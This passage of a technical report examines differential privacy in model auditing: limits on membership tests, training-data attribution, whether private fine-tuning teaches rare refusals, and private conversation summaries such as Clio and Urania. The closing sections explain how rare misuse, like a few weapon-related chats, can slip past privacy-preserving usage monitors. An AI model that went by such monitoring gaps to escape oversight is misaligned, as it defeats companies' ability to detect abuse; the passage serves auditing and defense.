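A publisher who suspects that a developer trained on its articles without permission may need to prove that particular articles were used. DP limits how well any test can do this. At ε = 2 and negligible δ, a test with a 0.1% false positive rate has at most about a 0.74% chance of detecting an article that was used. At ε = 8, the guarantee imposes practically no limit at that false positive rate, and membership attacks on privately fine-tuned models still worked fairly well.

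Evidence from many documents can add up even when ε is small. Suppose a publisher has 10,000 similar documents and flips a coin to decide whether to put each one online. A developer then trains on all the published ones at ε = 0.1. A guess about whether any one document was in the training data can be right at most 52.5% of the time, but that allows about 5,250 correct guesses across all 10,000. Chance would give 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so 5,250 would be very strong evidence that the developer trained on the published documents. Real tests would probably be less accurate, and few publishers hold back documents at random.

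A failed test can therefore mean either that a document wasn't used in training or that it had almost no influence on the model. Even if each document had almost no influence, the developer may have gained a lot from the collection as a whole, and using it without permission may be wrong even if it had no influence at all. A small ε is evidence about the influence of single training examples. To find out which data a developer used, an auditor would do better to inspect the developer's records.

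### Tracing behavior to training examples

*Training-data attribution* tries to identify which training examples caused a certain behavior. A standard measure is how much the probability of the behavior would change if the model were trained without one example. DP directly limits this change, by the same formula given earlier. At ε = 0.3 and δ = 0, no example can change the probability by more than about 15 percentage points. This limit would rule out nearly all the influential pairs of images that Feldman and Zhang found in ordinary models.

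Under a strict guarantee, an attribution method that finds no influential example may be working correctly. The behavior still comes from the data, through patterns that many examples share. An auditor could instead remove whole groups of documents, such as everything from one website, and retrain. This can have a large effect even under DP.

If the privacy guarantee is loose, an audit that finds no influential examples is harder to interpret. A single document might affect the model's behavior, but the random noise in each training run could hide that effect unless the auditor compares many runs. Approximate methods that avoid retraining could also miss it.

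Attribution can also conflict with privacy when it is used to explain a model's decisions. *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey, lists influential training examples as one form of explanation. Showing such an example to a user reveals a training record, and the model's privacy guarantee doesn't cover this because finding the example requires going back to the training data. The survey reports that explanations are more likely to expose outliers and members of minority groups, partly because their records appear in explanations more often.

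Explanations that use only the model and the user's own input don't have this problem. For instance, a *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that most affected a decision. Computing one for a private model is post-processing, so an auditor can make any number of them without weakening the guarantee. The noise in the weights might make these explanations less clear or accurate than those for an ordinary model, and the flatter output probabilities of private language models could make it harder to see which words mattered.

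### Safety behavior learned from few examples

The results on rare groups suggest that private fine-tuning might fail to teach a model behavior that appears in only a few examples. A developer might teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests with thousands of examples, of which only a few dozen concern some unusual danger. The chatbot should still learn to refuse in general despite clipping and noise, because all the examples show refusals, but it might not learn to refuse requests involving the unusual danger, much as a private network failed to learn a digit from 50 images. The effect might be small if the chatbot could recognize that danger from what it learned about other requests.

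An average refusal rate would hide a failure of this kind. To look for it, an auditor could fine-tune the same chatbot with and without DP until both versions have the same average refusal rate, then compare their refusal rates on types of request that had many fine-tuning examples and types that had few.

The developer may be able to avoid the problem altogether by fine-tuning privately on the sensitive data first, then training without noise on examples of dangerous requests and refusals, which usually don't contain anyone's private data. The privacy guarantee still holds because the second stage doesn't use the sensitive data.

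Private fine-tuning might also protect a model's existing safety behavior, because clipping and noise would reduce the influence of a few harmful examples in a customer's data. As with poisoning, this protection would weaken as the number of harmful examples grows.

### Private summaries of how people use a model

Auditors also study how people use a model after its release. Reading users' conversations would invade their privacy, so companies use language models to summarize the conversations in bulk. Anthropic's system, Clio, removes personal details, groups similar conversations, drops small groups and describes the rest. These protections have no formal guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed in tests on a local copy of the system that they could fail.

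Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, present a system from Google that does have one. It adds noise to the summaries and has no effect on how the chatbot was trained:

1. A private algorithm chooses central points for groups of similar conversations, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
2. The system adds noise to the size of each group and drops those that fall below a threshold.
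3. A language model picks up to five words from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system counts the words in each group, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
4. A language model writes a summary from those words alone.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics in a non-private system's summaries it also covered. The total ε below adds up the budgets they report for the separate steps:

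| Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| no privacy | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strictest. Between ε = 17 and ε = 14, the number of groups fell by only 11%, while topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private grouping systematically leaves out certain types of conversation, but they couldn't identify which types from their evaluation.

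From the weakest to the strictest privacy setting, the private summaries' overlap with the non-private ones also fell by about half for single words and by two-thirds for pairs of words. But the private summaries stayed about as close in overall meaning to the non-private ones at every setting, and a language model judge preferred the private version in 62% to 70% of comparisons. A reader could find the private summaries clear and convincing without noticing that most of the topics were missing.

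This is a serious limitation for detecting violations of safety policies, which Liu and colleagues mention as one possible use of such summaries. Twenty conversations about making a weapon, among a million others, would probably not form their own group. Even if they did, the fixed list of about 200 words might not include one that describes them. Noise can also push an empty group past the size threshold, in which case the system gives it random words and summarizes conversations that never took place.

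Clio also hides rare misuse because it drops small groups, so DP isn't the only cause. Any summary that protects individual conversations will have trouble reporting something that only a few of them contain. Urania's guarantee covers one conversation rather than one user, so a person who discusses the same unusual subject in hundreds of conversations could still stand out. That might help an auditor find a persistent attacker, but it could equally expose a patient with a rare disease.

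Private summaries are better suited to studying common uses of a chatbot than to finding rare misuse. To find rare misuse, a company could run a separate detector on individual conversations and let a few authorized staff review what it flags. The privacy guarantee for published summaries allows this because it covers only what the company releases.
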